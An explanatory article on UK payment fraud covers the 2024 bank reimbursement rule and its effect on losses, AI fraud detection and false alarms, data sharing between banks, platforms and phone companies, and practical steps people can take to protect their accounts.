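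Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending them money. The bank that received the money must share the cost, so it has a strong reason to find mule accounts. Before the rule changed, it could leave the loss to the victim or the victim's bank.

Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports on an independent review of the scheme's first year, published by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). The review found that the PSR's APP fraud policies had reduced losses and delivered a net benefit. This is better evidence than a count of closed accounts because it concerns the money people lost.

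The improvement may not have lasted. APP losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, up 22% from a year earlier, according to Business Quarter. Losses might have risen more without the rule. But the rule can't prevent scams that neither bank recognises, and criminals can take payment by card or move the money on before anyone complains.

### How AI and shared data help detect fraud

Fraud detection software compares a payment or login with the customer's normal behaviour. It might flag a new device, an unusual amount, or someone pasting in details that the customer normally types. Machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases, can weigh hundreds of these signs at once. The software can catch a criminal who has the right password but behaves differently from the real customer.

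UK Finance says banks stopped 70p in every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. The figure covers all their defences, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed. It can also make the defences look better than they are. If a criminal tries the same £100 payment three times and succeeds on the third, the bank has stopped 67p in every £1 attempted, but the criminal still gets the full £100.

In a test with a major online platform, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts when UK Finance shared its members' intelligence. UK Finance doesn't say how many fraudulent adverts the platform still missed or how many honest ones it removed.

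#### The cost of false alarms

Even accurate software can flag far more honest customers than criminals, because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank has a million logins in a day and criminals are behind 100 of them. Its software catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 criminals and about 10,000 honest customers, so more than 99% of the alerts will be false. If staff spend ten minutes on each alert, they will need almost 1,700 hours to check one day's alerts.

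The bank could make the software less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more fraud. Shared data can help with both problems. SIM changes and logins from a new phone are both common, but it is much rarer for a customer to have both on the same day. A bank that learns about the SIM change from the phone company can investigate those customers first.

Some customers face more false alarms than others. An article by Claire Maillet in the Public Sector Counter Fraud Journal (2025) examines conflicts between fraud controls and customers who stammer. For example, a call centre that treats long pauses as a sign of an impostor could repeatedly lock these customers out of their accounts. An error rate averaged across all customers would not show this problem.

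### Who should act, and who should pay?

Cifas wants stronger enforcement and more data sharing. UK Finance also wants more data sharing, and wants technology and phone companies to have legal duties to prevent fraud and to contribute financially. Banking is currently the only sector that has to refund victims, so banks would benefit if other companies shared the cost.

UK Finance argues that most APP fraud begins on other companies' services. UK Finance (2026) gives the following breakdown for 2025:

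| Where the scam began | Share of cases | Share of losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online | 66% | 32% |
| Phone calls and texts | 17% | 28% |
| Email | 1% | 7% |
| Other | 5% | 8% |
| Unknown | 11% | 24% |

The case for making online platforms pay looks stronger by number of cases than by money lost, because the average scam that began by phone cost more than three times as much as one that began online. The table covers only scams in which victims sent the money themselves. Most cases in Cifas's database are identity frauds and takeovers, which stopping scam adverts would probably reduce less.

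Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026) reports that UK Finance has accused technology companies of profiting from fraud on their platforms. A platform that sells an advert to a scammer earns money from it, while a bank may have to refund the victim. Making the platform pay part of the refund would give it more reason to check advertisers. However, the platform might also turn away honest small businesses that are hard to check, and companies would argue over who was responsible for a scam that moved from an advert to a messaging app to a phone call.

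Platforms have mostly acted voluntarily. Major platforms signed an Online Fraud Charter in 2023, and intelligence from Meta helped Nigerian police find and raid a scam centre in January 2026. The Home Office says platforms now share more data but broader progress is uneven. From 2027, some of the largest services will be legally required to stop people seeing fraudulent paid adverts. The regulator, Ofcom, will be able to fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

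Phone companies point to the calls and texts they block, but say legal uncertainty makes it harder to do more. Their trade body, CCUK, told the Home Office that stopping fraud depends on companies sharing information quickly, proportionately and with confidence that it is legal. According to Mobile News' *Telecoms providers get green light to share data in fraud fight*, CCUK published guidance in September 2026 on when companies can share information, after some had held back from doing so.

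The law already lets firms share more information about economic crime than they do. Macfarlanes' *Data sharing under ECCTA* explains that a 2023 act lets them share it directly or indirectly, but the Home Office has heard that few use the indirect route. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Economic Crime Information Sharing* (2026) says firms often lack the confidence to share because they fear legal challenges. The Home Office's *Economic crime information sharing* (2026) asked for evidence on these problems.

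Wider sharing also creates a privacy risk, because a mistaken suspicion can spread from one firm to many. Members need clear evidence to file a case with Cifas, but a quick warning between companies may be based on much less evidence. For example, a phone company might warn several banks about a number that makes hundreds of short calls, when the number belongs to a woman who runs a taxi firm. If the banks all restrict her accounts, she may struggle to find out who made the mistake. Sharing a specific fact that soon goes out of date, such as a recent change of SIM, is less risky than labelling someone a suspected fraudster.

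There is also a good case for more enforcement. Fraud prosecutions have fallen by 56% since 2015, according to EMM Legal's *Fraud Strategy 2026–2029 Announced*. A UK-wide police campaign in February 2026 led to a record 557 arrests, but that was only about one for every 50 frauds that victims in England and Wales report in an average month. Many offenders are abroad, so police often can't arrest them without help from other countries.

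### What can individuals do?

Your email account is the first one to secure, because a criminal who controls it can reset the passwords for many others. The steps below protect against different parts of these frauds.

| Step | What it protects against |
| --- | --- |
| Use a different password for every account, ideally with a password manager | Criminals trying a password leaked from one website on others |
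| Use passkeys where you can, or an authenticator app instead of texted codes | Fake login pages (passkeys only) and SIM swaps |
| Never share a one-time code, and call back on an official number if someone claims to be from your bank or phone company | Callers who need your help to get into your account |
| If your phone unexpectedly loses signal, use another phone to call your network and bank | Further losses after a SIM swap |
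| Check your credit reports for accounts and searches you don't recognise | Identity fraud that has gone unnoticed |

Checking your credit report won't stop the first fraudulent application, but it can help you catch it before a debt collector calls. If you know someone has stolen your details, you can also pay for Cifas's Protective Registration, which prompts Cifas members to make extra checks on applications in your name. It may slow your own applications, and it won't protect you at lenders outside Cifas or stop someone from taking over an account you already have.

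You can forward scam texts to 7726 for free. These reports help phone companies block similar messages, and investigators used them to find the SIM farms.
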